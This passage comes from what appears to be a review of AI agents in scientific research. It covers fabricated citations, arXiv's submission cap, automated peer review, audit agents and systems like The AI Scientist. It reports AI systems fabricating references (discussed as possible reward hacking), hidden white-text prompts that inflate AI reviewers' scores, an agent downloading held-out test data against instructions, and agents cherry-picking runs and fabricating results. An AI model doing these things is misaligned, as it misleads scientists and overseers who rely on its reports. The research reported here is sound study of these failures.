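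Another approach is to run many reasonable analyses and report the whole spread of results, which agents make easy. But it is hard to decide which analyses are reasonable. Researchers usually list the possible choices in advance, but *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites work by Bertran and colleagues in which about a third of 1,120 choices made by agents were not on the list. At least one of the missing choices changed the conclusion.

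These methods don't stop a person from selecting results. The replay correction assumes that the scientist wrote the prompt without looking at the data, so it doesn't cover someone who rewords the request until the agent finds an effect. Bertran and colleagues therefore want scientists to publish every prompt they used, along with the code and data.

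## Writing the paper

Language models produce clear, correctly formatted scientific prose on almost any subject within seconds. But the prose reads equally well whether or not the evidence supports its claims, and Kong and colleagues warn that this fluency can hide unsupported ones.

Scientists delegate different amounts of the writing to AI. In polishing, the scientist writes the text and a model corrects the grammar or tightens the sentences. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that Claude helped them edit in this way. In drafting, the scientist supplies finished results and notes, and the model turns them into sections. In full writing, an agent writes up experiments that it also ran, as The AI Scientist does. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, worked somewhere between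 drafting and full writing, directing an agent that collected the data, analysed them and wrote the first draft.

A biologist who did the experiment would notice if a draft described eight cultures per group instead of six. When an AI agent runs the experiment, nobody remembers such details, so anyone checking a fully machine-written paper has to compare it with the logs.

### From logs to a manuscript

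An agent that writes up the yeast study would go through roughly these steps.

1. Collect the evidence. The agent reads the logs, tables and notes and lists the findings, ideally with the file that supports each one.
2. Outline. It picks a main claim and decides which findings belong in the paper.
3. Draft the sections. Methods and results depend most closely on the files, so they are a sensible place to start, and the abstract can wait until the end.
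4. Make the figures. It writes code that plots the growth curves from the results file.
5. Add citations, either by searching a database or from the model's memory.
6. Revise. A second model criticises the draft, and the agent corrects claims or drops them.

At step 3, the agent can type each number itself or have software insert it from the results file. The second is safer because a language model can miscopy a number, and a typed number won't update if someone reruns the analysis. At step 6, the agent can remove claims as well as improve sentences. Kong and colleagues describe ARIS, a system that ran more than 20 experiments overnight, deleted unsupported claims and raised its draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 over repeated rounds of review. Part of such a gain may come from smoother presentation.

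Kong and colleagues list scientific visualisation among the less explored parts of the field. A plot that code draws from a data file can mislead, for instance by using the wrong column or starting the axis at a value that exaggerates a small gap, but anyone with the file can redraw the plot to check it. A diagram of X opening a pore in the yeast's membrane has no data file to check it against, so if a model draws the pore in the wrong layer of the cell, only a reader who knows the biology will notice.

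### How much of the literature models help to write

By December 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of model-assisted writing, according to Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They counted 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT appeared, and used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how common each would have been without it. If a share q of papers contains a word and the trend predicts a share p, the share of model-assisted papers is at least:

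(q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts predicted not to contain the word implies that at least 25% were model-assisted. The true share is higher, because many model-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a set large enough that nearly every assisted paper should include one. This raised the estimate to 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

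The 89% includes papers in which a model edited only one paragraph. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. In 2025, it was 37% for full papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for those from other countries, which suggests that many authors use models for help with English. The method assumes that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, but some people now copy the models' style and others avoid it.

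Astronomy shows a similar rise. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates the share at 20% for 2024, 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026, though other assumptions would raise the 2025 figure to as much as 80%.

These estimates apply to large collections of papers and can't be used to identify which ones a model helped to write. Holzwarth and colleagues note that model-written text can be hard to distinguish from human writing and that automatic detectors have repeatedly proved inaccurate in tests. Inaccurate detection also weakens comparisons of quality between papers written with and without a model's help. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 papers in health informatics and concluded that model-assisted writing is not simply a sign of poorer work, but it relied on a detector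 to sort the papers.

### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes a reference one piece at a time, as it does any other text. It has learned from millions of reference lists which names, journals and title phrases tend to go with a subject. If it has not memorised a suitable paper, the most likely continuation is a mix of parts from real references. The biologist might receive a reference to a nonexistent paper on yeast membranes, with a real yeast researcher as author, a real journal and a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication.

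Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. Of the 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four databases, though the share was 35% for the five models released in 2026. Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the author list was right only 52% of the time. Typically, the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Some responses gave a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, such as a heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics article.

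Models seldom declined to answer when they lacked the information. Claude Opus 4.8, the main exception, declined 52% of the requests but still invented 21% of the references it supplied.

The post-training that turns base models into assistants may make them more likely to fabricate citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve versions of open models and found that fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate much more often, but not the base models. One explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well supported, and a grader who doesn't check the references will prefer an answer with more of them. Naboulsi trained a scoring program on surface features such as the number of citations, and it gave the post-trained models' answers the higher score 86%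 of the time.

Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". A model that simply follows the instruction to give sources would produce much the same results. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions where fabricating was most tempting, but it did not.

### How many reach published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Software searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic papers and corrected badly extracted titles, and a Google Scholar search resolved some of the rest. Formatting errors and obscure sources had left some references unmatched even before 2023, so they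 counted only the excess above that earlier level. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

An audit that Topaz's group published in *The Lancet* counted references whose identifier led to a different paper and whose title appeared in no major database. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers from January 2023 to February 2026. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

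Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ, even for PubMed Central, which both examined. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references there were invented by August 2025, or about one invented reference for every seven papers, at about 51 references per paper. The *Lancet* audit could not detect invented references that had no identifier, so its count is certainly too low. Zhao and colleagues' larger figure attributes the whole rise in unmatched references to AI, so it would be too high if anything else had made references harder to match. The true number probably lies between the two.

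Papers with invented references have passed peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented references that a detection company found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, each read by three to five reviewers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 such papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references at a computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

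Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Most affected papers contained only a few, so their authors probably accepted a model's suggestions without looking them up. These authors tended to have published less before 2023 and to work in smaller teams.

### Retrieval and automatic checks

The most effective remedy for invented citations is to let a model cite only papers that software has already found. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from records they were shown, and no model invented more than 1.2% of its citations in the first round. No model averaged more than 1.4% over further rounds, though the weakest reached 2.4% in some. Software can then delete any citation that isn't on the list, as it did in that study. But retrieval doesn't always work so well in commercial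 products. Naboulsi cites fabrication rates of 17–33% for legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering.

Even with retrieval, an AI can cite a real paper that does not support its claim, which is a harder problem than citing a paper that does not exist. *MuninAI* (2026) points to tests that check for the two problems separately. Most of PaperQA2's errors were unsupported claims, and finding them requires reading the cited paper.

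Tools that check finished reference lists produce many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five such tools on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
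| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms are a bigger problem when invented references are rare. Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, the largest preprint server, implies about four invented references in 1,000. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch all four but also flag about 500 sound ones. The test covered only three documents, so the false alarm rate on ordinary papers could be much lower. Badalova and Mayr recommend checking every flagged reference by hand. Following the DOI is a good start, since *MuninAI* reports that models get this field wrong most often.

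### Typical faults of machine-written papers

Invented references are comparatively easy to find because a reader can check whether each one exists. Other faults are harder to see in the text. Ding and colleagues point out that a machine-written claim may rest on a weak comparison, a run that nobody can reproduce or a result picked from many attempts.

Overclaiming is the most familiar fault in AI-written papers, and scientists have complained about it in Kosmos's work. Suppose dye entered more yeast cells only at the highest of five doses of X. An AI-written draft might conclude that X "kills yeast by disrupting the membrane", although the experiment showed only that the membrane leaked at one dose. Published papers mostly report successes in confident language, so a model that imitates them will tend to do the same.

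Vague caution can also mislead. "We performed additional analyses to ensure robustness" sounds careful, but it could describe an agent that ran eight analyses and reported only the one that worked. "Results may vary across conditions" is true of every experiment. A useful caveat identifies a specific gap, such as "we did not test the solvent alone at the highest dose", so readers know which experiment to do next.

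Agents also struggle to select what matters. A failed calibration takes up as much space in a log as the main finding, and a paper that follows the log gives them equal weight. The authors who graded the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues complained about the agents' prose too. In Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), the astronomer Ralph Wijers, who helped to run arXiv, described an extreme case, a four-page submission with fifty subsections, some of them empty.

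### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv doesn't put papers through peer review, but volunteer moderators look at each one before it appears. For most of its history, the work of producing a paper limited how many a person could send. That limit has weakened now that a full pipeline can turn out a paper for about $15. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from 1 October 2026 each submitter could send only two new papers per calendar month. arXiv describes the rule as a stopgap while it improves its moderation and decides what is reasonable for authors who use AI.

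| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the limit | 42,152 |

The October figure was another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions might have risen further without the limit, and one month is too short to judge its effect. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. Four colleagues who write together could therefore still submit eight papers a month.

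Contaldi's analysis suggests another reason. Mathematics submissions without a computer-science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and about two thirds of the increase came from growth in the number of authors. A limit on each person can't do much about that. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If both accounts are right, the limit would save moderators work without reducing total submissions much.

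Easier writing alone probably didn't cause the surge. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate, even as chatbots became common writing aids. Growth then jumped between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Contaldi found the largest increases in fields that rely mainly on formal reasoning and writing. In particle physics, theory submissions grew by 21.6% in 2026, up from 4.3% the year before, while growth in experimental submissions slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. The timing is consistent with agents causing the surge but doesn't prove it.

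arXiv had already tightened its rules twice. In October 2025, according to Singh (2025), it began to require proof of peer review for survey and position papers in computer science. In May 2026 it introduced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI output in a paper. Maruccia lists leftover chatbot remarks such as "here is a summary" among the examples, and The Insider adds references that do not exist. Moderators still have to find those signs. Xataka puts the September load at about 1,300 papers a day for 150 to 300 volunteers, or between four and nine papers each, every day of the month.

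## Checking whether a result is right

arXiv's moderators can spot an empty section or a leftover chatbot remark, but they don't check whether a paper's results are right. That takes far longer, and AI has sped it up much less than it has sped up the production of results. Kong and colleagues found this imbalance across the stages of research they surveyed. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, cite a figure from OpenAI that suggests its scale: 3.1 working days of agent activity for every day of human research. If people had to redo all of that work before trusting it, the agents would save them nothing. A scientist can therefore leave a stage to AI only as far as its mistakes are cheap to catch.

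### How false claims get past a good reviewer

Suppose agents produce 1,000 claims about yeast, and 10% of them are true. A reviewer correctly judges 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the agents | 100 | 900 |
| Passed by the reviewer | 80 | 180 |

The reviewer passes 260 claims, and only 80 of them, or 31%, are true. If a share b of all claims is true and the reviewer is right with probability r, the share of passed claims that are true is:

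br / (br + (1 − b)(1 − r))

If half of the claims were true before review, 80% of those the same reviewer passed would be true. A reviewer who works well for a careful laboratory can therefore do badly with agents that generate hundreds of unlikely claims. For 90% of the passed claims to be true in the first example, the reviewer would have to reject 99% of the false claims while still passing 80% of the true ones.

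A second reviewer helps if the two make their mistakes independently. In that case 64 true claims and 36 false ones pass both, so 64% of those are true. But if both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the second passes everything the first passed, and the share stays at 31%.

### From proof checkers to a model's own opinion

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight levels by how hard it is for an AI system to pass them with a wrong result. Five of the levels cover most of science.

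| Check | Where it is available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematics | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Executable test | Software, chip design, fitting equations to data | Anything the test doesn't cover, including ways to game it |
| Physical measurement | Chemistry, materials, biology | Whether the proposed cause produced the effect |
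| Expert opinion | Almost every field | Experts disagree, and a persuasive text can mislead them |
| A model's own opinion | Anywhere | Mistakes that the model makes both as author and as judge |

The checks are ranked by independence, not by the time or money they take. An expert can read a paper in an afternoon, while repeating an experiment on mice may take months, so scientists often settle for a weaker check. The bottom level is weak even for simple questions. Ding and colleagues note that ChemCrow's developers found GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct chemistry from its flawed chemistry.

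One study can need several of these checks. In the yeast study, software can verify the arithmetic and a plate reader can confirm that X slows growth, but deciding whether a leaking membrane explains the slowdown takes more experiments and an expert's judgment.

Sometimes the strongest check isn't possible yet. If an agent predicts the outcome of a clinical trial, a reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence is real, but nobody can check the prediction until the trial ends. A model's confidence score is not a substitute for that check. Programs that predict protein structures give a confidence score for each part, but the score is the program's own estimate, and it can be high for a wrong structure when the protein is unlike those in the training data.

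### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for any referee to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that computer checks confirmed a 76,000-line version posted five days after the first.

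Besides posing the question, people had built Lean and its library of formal mathematics over many years. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in a remark quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People also have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Ding and colleagues point out that a proof checker can't do this, because it only checks that the proof fits the statement it is given. That step was manageable here because the statement takes a few lines, however long the proof is. An empirical claim such as "X makes the membrane leak" has no equivalent in Lean.

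### How automated reviewers work

Most fields have to rely on people reading papers, and automated reviewers imitate this work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes the Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist. A model receives a paper and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, then writes five separate reviews, each with scores, strengths and weaknesses. It then acts as an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions, and accepts or rejects the paper.

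Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, built a more elaborate reviewer for AAAI-26, a large AI conference.

1. Software converts the paper into text and keeps the original file, so that the model can also see the figures.
2. The model examines the paper in five passes: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work.
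3. It combines its findings into a draft review.
4. It looks for unsupported claims in the draft and for places where the draft contradicts the paper.
5. It revises the review. A quality check then looks for problems such as a revealed author name, and a person inspects the serious ones.

The model receives the paper but not the code and logs, so it can catch a wrong equation far more easily than a reported experiment that was never run.

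### Agreement with human decisions

Sakana AI's team compared the Automated Reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's real decisions. As a human baseline, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers.

| | Human committees | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
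| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because the decisions on them came after the model's training data ended.

The AI reviewer matches human reviewers on balanced accuracy but makes the opposite kind of mistake, as it would accept about half of the papers that the conference rejected. Its plain accuracy on the older papers was 65%, the same score a reviewer would get by rejecting every paper.

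When good papers are rare, a lenient reviewer can accept more bad papers than good ones. If one paper in ten deserved acceptance, only 15% of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted would deserve it at its 2025 error rates, compared with 24% for a human committee. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different conference with a lower acceptance rate. Both percentages also depend on treating a committee's decision as correct, and committees often disagree.

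### Trials at conferences

The organisers of ICLR 2025 used AI to comment on reviews that people had written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews, whose reviewers could ignore the comments. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and that judges who didn't know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative.

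AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers a full AI review, clearly labelled as AI-generated and without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. But respondents also said that the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and dwelt more on minor issues.

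Committee members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. About 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would struggle to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Respondents volunteered and knew which review came from a machine, so the ratings may partly reflect attitudes to AI. Authors were the most favourable, perhaps because the AI review couldn't recommend rejection.

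At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. The two groups had almost identical acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32). But many reviewers ignored the rules, so AI may still affect reviewing. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a use that it prohibited. The organisers also hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who pasted the papers into a chatbot, and identified several hundred such reviews.

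It is unclear how many peer reviews AI now writes. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026. One classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and the other 5%.

### AI reviews against paid experts

The best evidence for AI reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard University study. It used 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers, from a service that pays experts to give detailed advice. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones and cited no invented sources.

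Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI and human reviews and rated the AI review higher in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. That is a small sample, but it matters more than GPT-5.5's ratings because models tend to favour text written by other models. King and Worthington tested for this bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still won.

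The experts' job was to help authors revise, not to decide whether a paper was sound enough to publish. The study therefore shows that AI can write better comments, but it doesn't measure how well AI separates true results from false ones or whether the comments improved the papers. Earlier comparisons conflict. King and Worthington cite one, on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

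### Leniency and manipulation

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that models give systematically higher ratings than people, though the tone of their reviews varies by model. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, Meta's model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by people.

According to *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviewers who use AI are more lenient than others toward weak papers, where leniency does the most harm, whoever wrote them. AI-assisted papers benefit most, mainly because more of them are weak. The extra leniency toward such papers was about 0.6 points when a model wrote the whole review and 0.1 when a person worked with AI. But models working alone as area chairs were harsher than people, so a conference can't correct for leniency with one fixed adjustment.

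AI reviewers can also penalise authors for being honest about a study's limitations. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites evidence that they are far more likely than human reviewers to repeat limitations the authors admit. If a biologist writes that the team did not test the solvent alone, an AI reviewer may repeat this as a criticism, but it may miss the same flaw if the paper doesn't mention it.

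Some authors manipulate AI reviewers by hiding instructions in white text on a white page. People can't see the text, but software extracts it with the rest of the paper. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that such instructions can push acceptance scores to nearly 100% in susceptible models, and that ICLR now treats them as research misconduct. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) added such text to 50 rejected papers. Even for the system with the smallest average score change, the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, so individual papers' scores could change a lot.

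*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that asking a model to rewrite a paper once, with no instructions aimed at the reviewer, raises the scores AI reviewers give it. A ban on hidden text doesn't prevent this, and it breaks no current conference policy, since authors may use AI to improve their writing.

Ding and colleagues explain why a system that reviews its own papers is especially likely to misjudge them. Models tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, and they learn to produce that kind of text. An agent that revises a paper until a similar model approves may therefore improve the wording without correcting a wrong result. A panel of different models reduces the problem only to the extent that their errors differ.

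### What research systems release

Running an agent's code can show that a paper's conclusions are wrong, but outsiders can do this only if they have the code. In an audit published in August 2026, Ding and colleagues recorded what had been disclosed about 24 runnable research systems.

| Disclosed | Systems, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) |
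| Seeds or run records | 9 (38%) |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

The first figure is an upper limit on what outsiders can rerun, since the team didn't test whether the code works. The figures for result selection and novelty checks are less certain than the rest. A second person relabelled ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first labeller on 90% of the labels for released material, but on only 60% for result selection and 60% for novelty checks.

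Nine of the systems fed their results back into the next step. In seven, the feedback came from an internal score or an automated reviewer, and the released material for another didn't show how its feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment. The sample is mostly computational, so it leaves out laboratory systems such as the yeast robots at Chalmers.

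### Audit agents

A complete record of a run is useful only if someone can find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves every request, analysis and version of its code in an organised archive. Separate audit agents search the archive, trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis.

To test them, the team took 50 claims from an astronomy project and altered 25 to make the results look better. An audit agent identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had access to the archive and 0.268 when it had only the written report. Auditors also did worse on records from Kosmos, where the evidence was harder to find. When the team raised one figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%, only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in another file that the summary referred to.

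In a second test, eight people each had an hour to find planted errors in a machine-written paper. Four had only the paper and the code, and they found one planted error in total. The other four also had audit agents and found an average of 3.5 each. This second group reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors. The other 19 may include real flaws as well as false alarms.

With four people in each group, the test can't show how large the benefit is. Planted errors also suit the method because each one contradicts the archive. A bad assumption that runs through a whole project is harder to find. In a genetics project, for instance, the system treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as one family, which makes no biological sense. A later audit caught this, but Queen and colleagues still conclude that experts must check the biological assumptions.

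The audit agents also found a real violation, in which the research system downloaded held-out test data despite an instruction not to. One agent traced the download to a specific round of work, and the team went back to the previous round, tightened the controls and continued from there.

### Claims as executable tests

Audit agents are language models, so their verdicts can vary from run to run. ARATest, a system by He and colleagues, instead uses ordinary code to reach the verdict. An agent translates a claim into a declaration of which quantities to compare, on which cases and by what rule. A second model checks that the declaration matches the claim. Fixed software then reads the reported numbers and returns one of three verdicts: holds, violated or inconclusive.

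According to the text of one published paper, a method trained a model 8.4 times faster than a rival. But the training times in the paper's table were 5,128.3 for the rival and 592.1 for the method, a ratio of 8.66, so the verdict was "violated". The declaration also sets the claim's scope. If the claimed advantage covers four named datasets and excludes a fifth, a loss on the fifth doesn't count against the claim.

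He et al. applied ARATest to 243 claims from 33 research projects, most of them published papers. Only 54 claims could be translated faithfully and matched to evidence. Of these, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Four of the violations came from the software that converted the papers into a structured format, and two were minor mismatches in the papers. The other two were numerical errors, which the papers' authors confirmed.

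ARATest was much better than language models at catching faults of this kind. The team planted 553 faults in tables from two papers, and ARATest caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 fault-free controls. Two AI judges given the same evidence caught 342 and 319, even though the one that caught 319 had a calculator. Both judges ran on GPT-6-Luna, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

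A verdict of "holds" means only that the reported numbers support the sentence, but those numbers may come from a flawed experiment. ARATest can also send an agent to rerun released code, for example with new seeds. Four of six such tests held and two were inconclusive. The agent may run the experiment wrongly, so ARATest treats a failure as a reason to investigate, not as a refutation.

The larger limit is how few claims the method can check. He and colleagues designed the tests around the same 243 claims, so the tests may cover less than 22% of claims in new papers. The method mostly can't check theorems or explanations of how something works. ARATest could check whether yeast grew more slowly at each dose of X, but a claim that X works by opening the membrane would still need new experiments.

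## Systems that go from idea to finished paper

These systems take a research topic and return a manuscript. Nearly all of them work on machine learning, where an agent can run every experiment on a computer. Human reviewers have accepted several of their papers, but an acceptance means little unless we know how much of the work people did and how many attempts failed first.

### The AI Scientist

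Sakana AI described the first version of The AI Scientist in a 2024 preprint and a second version in 2025. *Nature* published an account of both, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, in March 2026. The first version starts from a working program that people supply, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and tries variations on it. The second writes its own starting code and needs only a broad theme. It takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a paper, and goes through these phases.

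1. Ideas. A model writes proposals, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and keeps them in an archive that it builds on.
2. Novelty filter. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards any idea that too closely resembles published work.
3. Experiments. The system writes and runs many versions of the code in a tree search.
4. Manuscript. A model fills in a conference template from the notes and plots. It looks for papers to cite and writes a reason for including each one. A model that can read images checks that the captions match the figures.
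5. Review. The Automated Reviewer scores the result.

Each attempt in the tree search is a node containing a script, the plan behind it, its results and its plots. A node may run for at most an hour. If the program crashes or the image-reading model flags the plots as unclear or misleading, the system marks the node as buggy. It then picks several nodes to build on in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it picks the working node that a language model rates most promising based on its scores, its plots and how training went.

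The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which change or remove one part of a method to see what that part contributes. After each stage, a model chooses one node to start the next, and the system abandons the other branches. One run tested whether slowing down some of an image classifier's learning would stop it from relying on shortcuts, such as the colour of a digit instead of its shape. The system built a set of coloured digits, fixed a training crash, added photographs of faces and birds, and then varied parts of the method, such as the length of the warm-up period.

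Infinity Machine, described earlier, also branches from several previous versions, but it scores each one with an exact verifier. The AI Scientist uses a model to score branches instead, so it can select one with a tidy plot but a flawed experiment.

Newer models and larger searches both produced papers that received higher scores from the Automated Reviewer. However, the Automated Reviewer would accept about half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

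### The workshop test

With permission from ICLR's leadership, Sakana AI's team also submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were reading came from an AI, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The highest-scoring paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because it had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-written submission. The team's researchers judged that one paper was good enough for the workshop and that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

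The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three typical submissions would get about two acceptances on average, but they would get one or none 22% of the time. The result could therefore come from a system that matches the workshop's typical author or from one that is much worse.

No person edited the three papers, but people filtered the outputs at every stage, choosing papers that fitted the theme, were correctly formatted and had code that implemented the idea. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes this as picking three promising ideas out of 40. Sakana AI's team replies that the filtering only saved money, since without it the system would still have produced these papers along with others. The same papers would have existed, but the success rate would probably have been lower if the team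 had submitted everything. People also contributed substantially by checking that the code matched the idea, which machine-written papers often get wrong.

### One success among many attempts

If each paper has a chance p of acceptance and a developer submits n of them, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The 88% given earlier is the chance that at least one of 20 submissions is accepted if each has a 10% chance (1 − 0.9^20). Also with 20 submissions, a system with a 2.5% chance per paper would succeed at least once 40% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would do so 99% of the time. Any of the three systems could therefore lead to the announcement "our system's paper passed peer review". Reporting the number of acceptances along with the number of submissions would help distinguish them, since their expected acceptances out of 20 are 0.5, 2 and 4.

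The same arithmetic applies across developers. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, counted 139 public code repositories for AI research agents on 10 June 2026. If each project submitted one paper with a 1% chance of acceptance, there would be a 75% chance that at least one got in, and each developer could truthfully report only one attempt.

A system can also select results within a single run, where its developer may not see it. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested the second version of The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that both systems ran an experiment several times and wrote up only the best outcome, and that they fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. Shah said that finding this took "a lot of sleuthing". Jeff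 Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, responded that his team does not advocate publishing the system's output as it stands.

### What people did in other systems

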